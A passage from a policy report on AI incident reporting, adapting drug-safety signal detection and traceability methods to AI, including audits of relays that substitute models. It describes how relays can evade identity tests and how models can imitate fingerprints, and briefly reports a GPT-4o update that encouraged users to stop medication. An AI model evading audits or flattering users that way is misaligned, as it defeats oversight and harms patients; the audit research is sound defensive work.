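Kiguba and colleagues also summarise earlier trials, mostly from rich countries. An educational programme in Spain doubled reporting, and reminders in Sweden raised it by half. A Cochrane review found a threefold increase when education came with reminder cards and forms, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low. One combined programme increased reporting fourteenfold. When Australian pharmacies added a reporting module to their software, reporting rose, but the gain faded within a year.

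If a country where people report 6% of harms matched the Ugandan improvement, its reporting rate would rise to about 10.4%, and the chance that ten harms produce at least one report would rise from 46% to 67%. Tripling the reporting rate to 18% would raise that chance to 86%. Both gains would be useful, but most harms would still go unreported.

Reporting rates can be much higher in some fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply some cases that nobody else reports. However, bird strikes are easy to report because they are usually obvious and nobody on board is to blame.

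### Protecting people who report

Fear of blame is a bigger obstacle to reporting with AI, especially for companies. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database, which he founded, has not received the company data he hoped for because a plaintiff's lawyer would like nothing more than to find a detailed internal account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

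McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but an importing country would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, which are politically easier to collect. An importing country that did so would postpone collecting reports of mistranslated prescriptions and refused loans, the cases it is best placed to notice.

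Another approach is to promise not to punish people for what they report. Wei and Heim warn that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports, so they suggest a separate system for each. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would make reports compulsory for a narrow set of grave events and voluntary for everything else.

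The success of India's proposed no-penalty database would depend on whom potential reporters fear. An Indian bank that fears its regulator might well report. A developer in California probably fears American courts more, and India's promise not to penalise it would not stop those courts from demanding its records. The nurse who used a chatbot against the rules fears her employer, so a promise that bound only the government would be of little use to her. To protect her, the law would also have to stop hospitals from disciplining staff for what they report.

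### Reporters who don't know a model was involved

A patient with a rash usually knows that she took a pill, but some people harmed by AI may not know that an AI was involved. Training, apps and legal protection encourage reporting only by people who already suspect a product, so with AI they will help some groups much more than others.

They should carry over best to nurses, bank complaint staff and others whose employers tell them which AI tools they are using. These people see many cases and can learn what to look for, as the Ugandan health workers did. An app would also suit people who open a chatbot themselves, since they know which one they used. A reporting button inside the chatbot would be simpler, and China's 2023 measures already require providers to give users a way to report problems. But those reports go to the company, so an importing country would have to require the company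 to send it a copy.

A borrower turned down by an AI model may think a bank clerk made the decision, but she can still describe what happened, when, and which company she was dealing with. A form that asks only for those facts would let her report the harm, and officials could find out later whether a model was involved. She is also more likely to have heard of the consumer protection office or banking ombudsman than of a new AI hotline. If officials then told her what they had found, she would see that her report had mattered, and might learn that a model had assessed her.

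Few people complain even to familiar offices, though. Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. The victims had lost money, and many must have known it.

Better reporting may not help with harms that are visible only across many people. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too diffuse or too private for individual reports. For example, a banking regulator could require lenders to report their loan refusals each year by district and type of income, then look for patterns in the data.

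## How scattered reports become a signal

Although most harms go unreported, a large drug regulator still receives more reports than its staff can study one by one. Companies send the American FDA nearly two million reports a year, and the public sends several hundred thousand more, according to *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022). Many describe side effects that doctors already know about, or illnesses the patient would have had anyway. Analysts have to find the few groups of reports that point to something new.

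### From report to signal

EU law defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, or something new about a known link, and that is convincing enough to justify checking. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), something new about a known link could be a change in how often a reaction occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. For example, if doctors expect a medicine to cause a rash in adults, reports that the rash has begun to appear in babies would be a signal.

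The EU handles a signal in six steps:

1. Detection: analysts look for possible signals by reading reports, running statistics, or both.
2. Validation: they remove duplicates and check whether the remaining cases support a new link. For example, they ask whether the leaflet already mentions the reaction, whether it began at a plausible time after the first dose, and whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug.
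3. Confirmation: a lead country or an appointed expert has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug safety committee should look at the signal.
4. Prioritisation: the committee decides how urgent it is.
5. Assessment: reviewers examine all the available evidence, including trials and laboratory studies, to determine whether the risk is real.
6. Recommendation: the committee proposes what to do, such as adding a warning.

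Most of these steps would work for AI. Suppose an official notices several reports that a chatbot recommended dangerous doses of medicine. To validate the signal, she could compare any screenshots, check whether any of the reports describe the same conversation, and find out whether the developer already warns about the problem. A full assessment would probably require the developer's logs.

A signal can fail at any stage. The EU calls a signal "refuted" if reviewers cannot establish a causal link at the time, so later reports can reopen it.

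### The two-by-two table

To measure how dangerous a drug is, analysts would ideally compare people who took it with similar people who didn't. A database of reports cannot provide this comparison. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that it covers only people who took some drug, and has little information about how many others took the same drug without trouble.

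Analysts compare the reports on one drug with the reports on other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. If a drug has no special link to liver failure, liver failure should make up about the same share of its reports as it does of reports on other drugs.

The same comparison works for AI models. In this invented example, an authority has 2,000 reports, of which 200 concern model A.

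| | Dangerous dosing advice | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 6 | b = 194 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 12 | d = 1,788 | 1,800 |
| Total | 18 | 1,982 | N = 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other. Dosing advice makes up 3% of the reports on model A and 0.67% of the reports on other models:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.0067 = 4.5

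The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it divides the dosing reports by the other reports on the same model:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = ad / bc = 10,728 / 2,328 = 4.6

The two are close because dosing advice is rare, which makes b nearly as large as a + b.

Six reports could still be a coincidence. The chi-squared test measures how far the table departs from what one would expect if the model and the harm were unrelated. With Yates's correction, which subtracts N/2 so that small samples don't look more convincing than they are, the formula is:

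χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 8.5

If there were no link, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, combined these measures into a rule that analysts still use. The rule flags a drug and an event for a closer look if the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4, and there are at least three cases. Model A meets all three conditions.

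The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that one would expect. Model A accounts for 10% of all reports, so without a special link it should account for about 10% of the 18 dosing reports, or 1.8. The IC compares this expected number, E, with the six that arrived:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(6.5 / 2.3) = 1.5

An IC of 0 means as many reports arrived as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. Adding 0.5 to both numbers keeps tiny counts from producing huge results. If one report arrived where 0.01 were expected, the simple ratio would be 100, but the IC only about 1.6, which corresponds to a ratio of three.

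Analysts then calculate a cautious lower bound. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a study of heart damage from cancer drugs, uses this approximation:

Lower bound = IC − 3.3 × (a + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (a + 0.5)^(−3/2) = 0.08

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish organisation that runs VigiBase for the WHO, looks for an IC with a lower bound above zero, according to *A Disproportionality Analysis for Association of Systemic Capillary Leak Syndrome with COVID-19*. Model A only just meets this threshold. With five dosing reports instead of six, the lower bound would be −0.24, although Model A would still meet the 2001 criteria.

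The European Medicines Agency's rule requires three reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. Model A's interval runs from 1.7 to 11.9, so the model meets this rule too.

A ratio of 4.5 does not mean that model A is 4.5 times as dangerous as other models, because its users may ask about medicines more often. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that people misuse these ratios to claim that a drug caused a harm or to calculate how common the harm is, which can cause unjustified alarm.

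### The small country's problem

Suppose a smaller country has the same pattern but a third as many reports. It has 67 reports on model A, including two about dosing, and 600 on other models, including four about dosing.

| Measure | Threshold | 2,000 reports | 667 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Chi-squared | At least 4 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Reports of the harm | At least 3 | 6 | 2 |
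| Lower bound of the IC | Above 0 | 0.08 | −1.4 |

The PRR is the same, but the pattern now fails every other test. The PRR's confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 24, so the data are compatible with model A being no worse than the others or far worse.

The country would do better to read the reports than to lower its thresholds, which would leave it with many more coincidences to investigate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends statistics for databases that receive too many reports for staff to examine individually, but 667 reports are few enough to read. Two screenshots in which a model recommends the same tenfold overdose of the same drug may be better evidence than six vague complaints.

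The country can also pool its reports with those of other countries. Three countries like this one would together have almost exactly the numbers in the first example, enough to show a signal that none of them could see alone. VigiBase does this for medicines, with reports from more than 140 countries by March 2021, according to *Big data- and machine learning-based analysis of a global pharmacovigilance database*. Pooling also provides a much larger and more varied set of products to compare with.

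Pooling can hide a local problem, though. Suppose 70 of a model's 10,000 reports worldwide concern dosing, about the same share as for other models. If 10 of the 100 reports from Swahili speakers concern dosing, the model may have a serious fault in Swahili that the worldwide figure hides. The European Medicines Agency found that analysing subgroups such as regions and age groups separately improved results in large international databases, but might not do so in small ones. Countries would therefore get the most from an AI database by pooling their reports first and then dividing them by language.

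### How well the methods work

Evans and colleagues tested their criteria on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 339 were known adverse reactions, which shows the method could find real ones. Another 62 were probably due to the patients' underlying illness, and only 80, about one in six, were new leads that needed further investigation.

Later studies, summarised by the European Medicines Agency, found that disproportionality analysis detects many reactions earlier than other methods, though it works less well for some types of reaction. Where analysts set the thresholds matters more than whether they use the PRR or a similar measure. Thresholds that are too low waste staff time on false alarms, while those that are too high delay warnings or prevent them altogether. The share of signals that turn out to be real seems to fall the longer a drug has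 been on the market.

Some false signals are unavoidable because analysts test so many combinations. An authority that checked 100 models for 50 kinds of harm would make 5,000 comparisons, and if chance produced a signal in 1% of them, it would have 50 false signals to investigate. A 2026 study of Japanese data, *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, still uses the 2001 criteria but adds a statistical correction for this problem. Tan and colleagues favour newer methods that estimate how strong each signal is and how uncertain the estimate is. A strength of 1.5 with an interval of 1.45 to 1.65 is much more informative than the same strength with an interval of 1.05 to 4.95.

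These results don't show how well the methods would work for AI. Even among drug databases, performance varies with the range of products they cover, so the European Medicines Agency advises each organisation to test its system on its own data. To do that, an AI authority would need a list of faults that developers have already confirmed. It could then check how many of those faults its reports would have revealed, and how early.

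### Publicity, duplicates and masking

Publicity can create a signal or hide one. Suppose a newspaper reports that model A gives dangerous doses, and ten more people then report old conversations about dosing. Model A now has 16 dosing reports out of 210, and its PRR rises from 4.5 to 11.4 although the model hasn't changed. If the newspaper covers a privacy scandal instead, the story might prompt 200 reports about model A that are unrelated to dosing. The PRR would fall to 2.25 and chi-squared to 1.9, so the dosing signal would disappear.

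Duplicate reports distort small databases the most. If a patient and a nurse both report the same bad answer in the country with 667 reports, the country will seem to have three dosing cases instead of two. That single duplicate raises the PRR to 6.6 and chi-squared to 5.0, so the pattern now meets all of the 2001 criteria. AI incidents may be especially prone to duplicate reports, because a screenshot can spread to thousands of people who never had the conversation.

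A third problem is masking, in which reports about one product hide a signal about another. If model B is also bad at dosing and adds 60 dosing reports to the first example, dosing advice makes up 3.9% of the reports on models other than A, compared with 3% for model A, and model A's PRR drops to 0.8. Analysts can remove model B's reports and recalculate if they suspect model B. But if every model gave dangerous doses equally often, each would have a PRR of about 1, and removing one model's reports would not reveal the fault. Disproportionality analysis is therefore bad at finding faults that all models share, which could be common in AI if developers train on similar data.

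### What counts as the product

Analysts can count drug reports by active substance, but AI reports are harder to group because they might name an app, a company, a model or a particular version. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting systems that collect many people's reports about one defined AI system, look for patterns and act on them. Its examples of AI systems include ChatGPT, a tool that writes up doctors' appointments, and an algorithm that several banks use for loan decisions.

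A narrow definition can make a fault easier to see. Suppose five of model A's six dosing reports concern a version released in April that has only 40 reports in total. That version's PRR would be about 19. But if the six reports were spread evenly over three versions, each would have two, below the minimum of three.

The best solution is probably to record every level a report reveals and run the calculation for each. Drug regulators do something similar, since a signal may concern every product that contains an active substance or only one company's tablets. With AI, a fault in the underlying model should appear in many apps, while a fault in one bank's instructions to the model should appear only in that bank's app.

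The PRR also depends on which products analysts use for comparison. A health chatbot would have a high PRR for dosing advice if analysts compared it with coding assistants, because few people ask coding assistants about medication. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* describes a pilot study that compared four drugs with others in the same therapeutic area instead of with all drugs. An AI authority could likewise compare health chatbots with each other, though it would have fewer reports to work with.

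Because hosted models change, analysts should also track reports about each model over time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that the problem was unusually easy to notice because it affected all kinds of users and produced funny or shocking posts. A fault that affects few people, or is dull to read about, may never attract attention.

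A weekly count of reports might reveal such a fault. The European Medicines Agency suggests a similar check for drugs, but warns that few researchers have tested it and that reports can also rise because more people are using the product.

### Turning stories into categories

A drug report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a reaction. Staff then translate the reaction into MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "yellow skin" and "jaundice" count as the same event. MedDRA has several levels of detail, and the second finest has worked well for detecting signals. The European Medicines Agency also suggests merging two terms if an ordinary reporter could not be expected to tell them apart.

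Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no standard vocabulary of this kind. One official might file a report of a dangerous dose under "medical misinformation", another under "hallucination" and a third under "translation error". Six reports of the same problem could then be split into three pairs, each too small to register as a signal.

It would help to record what happened to the person separately from what the model did, so that analysts can search for either. If a model translated 5 mg as 50 mg and a patient was poisoned, the entry would list an overdose as the harm and a translation error as the fault. Analysts should also keep the original text, because the first classification scheme will probably miss something important.

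Language models can do much of the sorting. Mengesha and colleagues used one to find matching cases in the AI Incident Database. Its decisions differed from those of human assessors no more than the assessors' decisions differed from each other, but they tested it on too few points to prove much. An importing country should still check a sample by hand, particularly in languages that models handle badly, because the model sorting the reports could make the same mistakes that people are reporting.

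Even a correctly sorted entry may cover more than one case. Mengesha and colleagues' tool estimated that the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two entries that summarised many conversations accounted for almost all of these.

### When nobody knows how much a model is used

If reports about a model double, the model may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or users may have become more willing to complain. The PRR avoids this problem by comparing proportions of reports, but a government that wants to know whether a harm is getting worse needs to estimate how much the model is used. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to work without good usage figures.

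Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately. They begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. An importing country might ask, "When nurses in Kenya ask a chatbot to translate a prescription, in how many conversations per year does it name the wrong medicine?"

Analysts use direct measurements if they have them. Otherwise they combine partial sources, such as surveys and company statements, or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analysts give no answer. They then compare two periods and place the harm in one of four categories.

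| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the estimate of bad chatbot responses to suicidal users in the United States, discussed in the previous section. The number of bad responses grew about 1.7 times from 2024 to 2025, but the number of conversations in which they could occur tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as "mitigating", with a probability of 59%. They put the chance that the data cannot support any category at 32%, and the chance that the harm is escalating at 10%.

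This example separates harm from use less well than it seems to. The number of bad responses is based on failure rates from OpenAI's own tests, so the improvement is only the one OpenAI reported. An independent source, such as a user survey or hospital records, would be a much better check.

The method also assumes that reporting habits stay the same. Suppose reports of mistranslated prescriptions in Kenya triple while use doubles. Harm per use appears to have risen by half. But if a training programme has doubled the share of harms that nurses report, harm per use has fallen by a quarter.

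For deliberate attacks, the method is often inconclusive because attackers don't disclose how often they try and many failures go unreported. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. This still shows a government where it needs better data before anyone can claim that the problem is growing or shrinking.

The other proposal borrows from the way health authorities describe epidemics. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, define six phases for a type of harm:

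- no evidence that it has occurred;
- rare;
- expanding rapidly, with no effective controls;
- endemic, meaning persistently common, and uncontrolled;
- endemic but with controls that reduce it;
- rare because the controls work.

They adjust the number of incidents for reporting delays, media attention and use, then look for changes in the trend.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where this can be tested, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how many miles their cars drive. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7%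 expected by chance. News reports were therefore almost no help in identifying the phase shown in the official data.

The number of incidents was roughly flat. Incidents per million miles appeared to decline, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark. Star counts don't show how often people use a tool, and they leave out commercial services. After adjusting for stars, the researchers date a lasting increase in deepfake harm to March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged.

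Abraham and colleagues' statistical rules classified the later period as endemic but controlled. The researchers called it "uncontrolled" instead because nobody had shown that any outside measure had lastingly reduced the harm. The choice is defensible, but it depended more on judgement than on the data, and the two labels call for different policies.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. As an example, they used incident reports to identify the self-driving company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its departure in 2023. But they already knew this history, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel could recognise an unfamiliar change while it was happening.

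An importing country would probably get more from Mengesha and colleagues' method, because it can start with one local question and a survey. The California comparison supports a more basic remedy, requiring companies to disclose use. With monthly counts of users and conversations by country, model and language, an authority could calculate rates instead of guessing.

### Nobody has the job of combining reports

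Even good statistics can't reveal a pattern across reports that nobody brings together. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including the EU, requires one organisation to report on what it controls. A developer reports on its model, a bank on its app and a public body on its own systems. No law or guideline requires anyone to combine reports across developers or compare models, and no body is responsible for maintaining the overall picture. If the same fault appears in several companies' models, it "has no addressee anywhere in the sample".

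Together, the three complaints at a bank and two at a hospital described at the beginning would meet the minimum of three cases. But the bank would report to the financial supervisor, if it reported at all, and the hospital would report to the health ministry. The hospital's two complaints would fall short of the minimum on their own, and the financial supervisor would have no reason to suspect that the fault extended beyond banking.

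Developers can fill part of this gap. Anthropic has a system called Clio that sorts conversations with its Claude models into groups and can reveal uses that nobody anticipated. An outside authority could not easily do the same because it doesn't have the conversations. But a developer cannot see its competitors' conversations, and it has reasons not to publicise what it finds.

Financial regulation offers a precedent for combining reports. Some rules on operational resilience require firms to group their incidents and look for common causes. Schwab and colleagues found no AI rule in their sample that does so. A country could give a similar task to its consumer protection agency or cyber agency, and require other regulators to send that agency a copy of any report that mentions AI. India's proposed incident database could also do this if the government builds it.

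A national desk would be a start for a small country, but it might receive only two reports of a dangerous fault. It would need a regional or worldwide pool of reports to find a third. The countries in that pool would have to describe harms in the same terms and know which model each report concerned.

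## Which model was involved

Matching a report to a model requires traceability, the ability to identify which model, version and host produced an output. Traceability is separate from causation. A hospital's log might show which model recommended ten times the correct dose, while doctors still disagree about whether the overdose or the illness killed the patient. Or a post-mortem might prove that an overdose recommended by a nurse's app was fatal when nobody knows which model the app used.

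If officials know which model was involved, they can write to its developer and warn other organisations that use it. If they also know the version, they can check whether the developer has already fixed the fault.

### Why the model's name is often missing

People who use a local app usually know only the app's name. A Kenyan app with a Swahili name that translates prescriptions may send every request to a model in California, and its maker may treat the model's identity as a trade secret. The maker may also have changed suppliers since the harm occurred.

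Even a correct model name may refer to several versions, because providers can change a hosted model without telling users. Some services also choose a model separately for each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began sending some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons at length. Two patients who ask the same question on the same day may therefore get answers from different models.

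Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further, merge it with another model or compress it, and then release the result under a new name. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a startup that adapts another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch. The original model's faults may survive in the new one, but users' reports will mention only the new name.

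### What batch numbers do for medicines

Drug regulators need several pieces of information to trace a medicine, and most of them have a rough equivalent in AI.

| Medicine | AI output |
|---|---|
| Brand name | Name of the app |
| Active substance | Underlying model |
| Manufacturer | Developer |
| Batch number | Version, with the instructions and filters in force |
| Importer or pharmacy | Host and any reseller |

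Batch numbers matter most for biological medicines, which come from living cells and can change when the manufacturing process does. Between 1998 and 2004, European doctors saw more cases of pure red cell aplasia, in which the body stops making red blood cells. The cause was a manufacturing change to Eprex, an anaemia drug. Only three drugs of its type were on the market, but *Biosimilars 101* describes identifying the one responsible as difficult and slow. It would be harder now, because there are more such drugs and one company's copy has three brand names.

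EU law now requires reports on biological medicines to identify the brand and the batch. The people filing these reports often know the brand but rarely the batch. *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites a 2020 Dutch study in which 76% of reports on one large group of these medicines had a traceable brand name and only 5% had a batch number. At that rate, if one bad batch led to 40 reports, only about two would identify it.

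Hospitals often lose this information within hours. *Initial Results of a Prospective Study and Identification of New Strategies* found no brand or batch recorded in the patient files it examined for medicines made from blood plasma. Nurses usually threw the package away right after giving the medicine. Staff could sometimes work out the batch from the stock on the ward, but in three of four adverse events they could not, because the ward had used too much of the product or the pharmacy held several batches. The nurses said they didn't know they should record this information, had no guidelines and were too busy.

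A nurse reporting harm from a chatbot may have no version number to copy down. Medical devices are easier to identify. In the EU and the United States, most carry a unique device identifier, a code with one part for the manufacturer and product and another for details such as the batch or serial number. For software, the second part gives the version. Under EU rules, a minor revision changes only that part, but a change that affects the software's performance or safety requires a new first part. A general chatbot is not a medical device, so its developer does not have to give it such an identifier.

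Traceability rules can also cover one product but not a similar one. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* points out that the EU's batch rule does not cover synthetic copies of biological medicines. One such copy went through eleven approval procedures, each with its own brand name for use in different countries, so a fault in the medicine could take longer to detect in a Europe-wide database. A fault in one AI model sold through eleven national apps would be similarly hard to detect in pooled reports.

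### Resellers and falsified medicines

A user can also report the wrong model in good faith when a reseller has supplied a different one. Medicines have a similar problem. *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe* gathered about 11,000 incidents involving bad medicines from news reports between July 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 47.5% involved falsified products, which misrepresent what they are or where they come from. Another 21.0% involved substandard products, which come from a genuine manufacturer but are of poor quality. Others involved products that were unregistered or diverted from their intended market.

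Resellers of AI models can cause all of these problems. Many operate relays, which forward a user's request to a model and return the answer. A relay may pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, carelessly degrade the genuine model's answers with bad settings, or sell the genuine model in a country that the developer has chosen not to serve. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that substitution can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as deceit.

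People use relays because they are cheap, accept local payment methods or get around regional restrictions. OpenAI's API, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial relays that do not disclose where they send requests. Their addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had shut down before the paper was finished. An official investigating a harmful answer from one of these relays might not find anyone to ask which model produced it.

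The researchers then tested eight models through each of three popular relays. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.8%) failed a test of the model's identity. On two relays, the answers from "GPT-5" most closely matched those of GLM-4, a small open-weight Chinese model. But in four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model. A dishonest reseller has little reason to supply a larger or newer model, so some of the failures may be errors in the test.

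Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly when the researchers used Google's own service, but only about 37% through the relays. The model still passed the identity test on all three relays. The relays may have changed its settings or instructions, but the researchers could not establish the cause. If users of these relays reported dangerous medical advice, officials might blame Google for a fault that its own service did not have.

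A newer audit covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays with questions that the genuine models usually get right and several cheaper ones get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer had at least one model that performed suspiciously badly, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The worst result came from a cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5", which scored 41%, compared with 100% for the official service.

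Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 combinations of relay and model, five were no longer suspicious and two had become suspicious. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, one relay's "GPT-6 Astra" sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not yet been awarded, as if some requests were going to an older model. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (pieces of text) than the official service did for identical requests. They may have added hidden instructions, which can change a model's behaviour, or inflated the count.

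These figures don't show how common substitution is. The relays were not a random sample, and one of the suspicious ones gave the model a coding assistant's instructions, which could explain its poor score. The audit also excluded relays that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, so it may have missed many that people in importing countries use.

### Comparing a service with the genuine model

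An official without access to a relay's records can still ask it questions and compare the answers with those of the genuine model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models have habits even when asked to choose at random, and these differ from one model to another. The test works as follows:

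1. Ask the developer's own service each of five questions 1,000 times and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Ask the relay each question 50 times.
3. For each question, use a chi-squared test to calculate p, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services behave identically.
4. Combine the five values of p into one.

Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the relay's model picks it in 20 of 50. Chi-squared is 7.9, which gives p = 0.005. Suppose the other four questions show nothing unusual and each has p = 0.5. A plain average would be about 0.4 and would hide the difference. The researchers instead use a formula that gives much more weight to small values:

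T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − p)] = 12.7

Combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π = 0.025

This is below 0.05, so the test flags the relay.

The researchers tried the method on 16 models, with each posing as each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, and collecting the reference answers cost less than a dollar.

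The test can wrongly flag a change of settings as a change of model. When the researchers kept the genuine DeepSeek Flash but told it to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. A bank's app always gives the model its own instructions, so the test would often flag an honest bank unless officials could copy those instructions. A relay that recognises the test questions can also send them to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one.

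The reference answers may also be hard to get. If a country's residents use relays because the developer doesn't serve them, the country may need a partner abroad to collect the answers.

Relays that substitute another model for only some requests are harder to catch. *KBF* (2026), which uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected 95% of simulated relays that did this for 15% of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways honest hosts run the same model, and an audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges. It also notes that partial substitution can't be detected from any single response. An official could therefore prove that a relay substitutes another model for a tenth of its requests and still not know whether that model gave the fatal answer.

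### Fingerprints from question sets

Comparing a relay's model with one other model can show that the two differ, but officials may also want to know which model the relay uses. Fingerprinting uses questions chosen to bring out differences between models. Software compares a service's answers with a library of answers from known models and picks the closest match.

Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap, the fingerprinting method behind their audit, on six services they had built, three of which secretly used a substitute model. It was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagged genuine services in 3% of tests and missed substitutes in 5%. A method that only tested whether two services gave the same range of answers was right 88% of the time and missed 19% of substitutes.

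Even a 3% error rate matters when most relays are honest. If 10 of 100 relays cheated, the fingerprint test would correctly flag nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about three honest ones. Officials should repeat the test and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

Fingerprints also work poorly when the substitute is closely related to the original model. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced GPT-6 Astra with Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their questions detected every simulated relay that switched models on all requests, 78% of those that switched on half and only 4% of those that switched on a quarter. Fingerprinting cannot identify a model missing from the library, which is a particular problem for small local models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* notes that developers can also train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

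### Tests for modified models

Provenance tests are meant to identify the original model behind a modified one. Suppose a tutoring app in Peru gives children dangerous advice and its maker claims to have built the model itself. If the model is a modified version of a Chinese one, officials would want to warn the Chinese developer and check other models derived from the original for the same fault.

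Nikolić and colleagues give both models short random prompts that have no obvious next word and count how often the two continue with the same word. They also compare the suspect with several unrelated models, because any two models will sometimes agree. If the tutoring model matched the suspected original on 300 of 1,000 prompts and no unrelated model on more than 180, the closer match with the original would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

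In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the relationships this method reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real relationships. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, which is small today. The method can fail if someone has retrained the model heavily or if the unrelated models are a poor comparison.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model descends from an original model by looking for inherited mistakes. The name comes from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars trace copies by the variations they share. The method selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then puts each question to the suspect with the options in different orders. The more often the suspect chooses the same wrong answers, the more likely it is to be a descendant.

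In a benchmark of 56 models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of unrelated pairs. At the same false alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' method found 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in how the models received their prompts. When every model received plain text, the best older method found 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma found 89.8%.

Stemma needs the original model's probabilities for each possible answer in order to choose its questions. These are available for open-weight models, but the developer may have to provide them for other models. The researchers did not test Stemma against someone deliberately hiding a model's origin. They warn against using a match as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

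### Watermarks

All of these tests examine a service as it is today. If the model has changed since March, they cannot show which model gave a harmful answer in March. A watermark might show this, because it is part of the answer.

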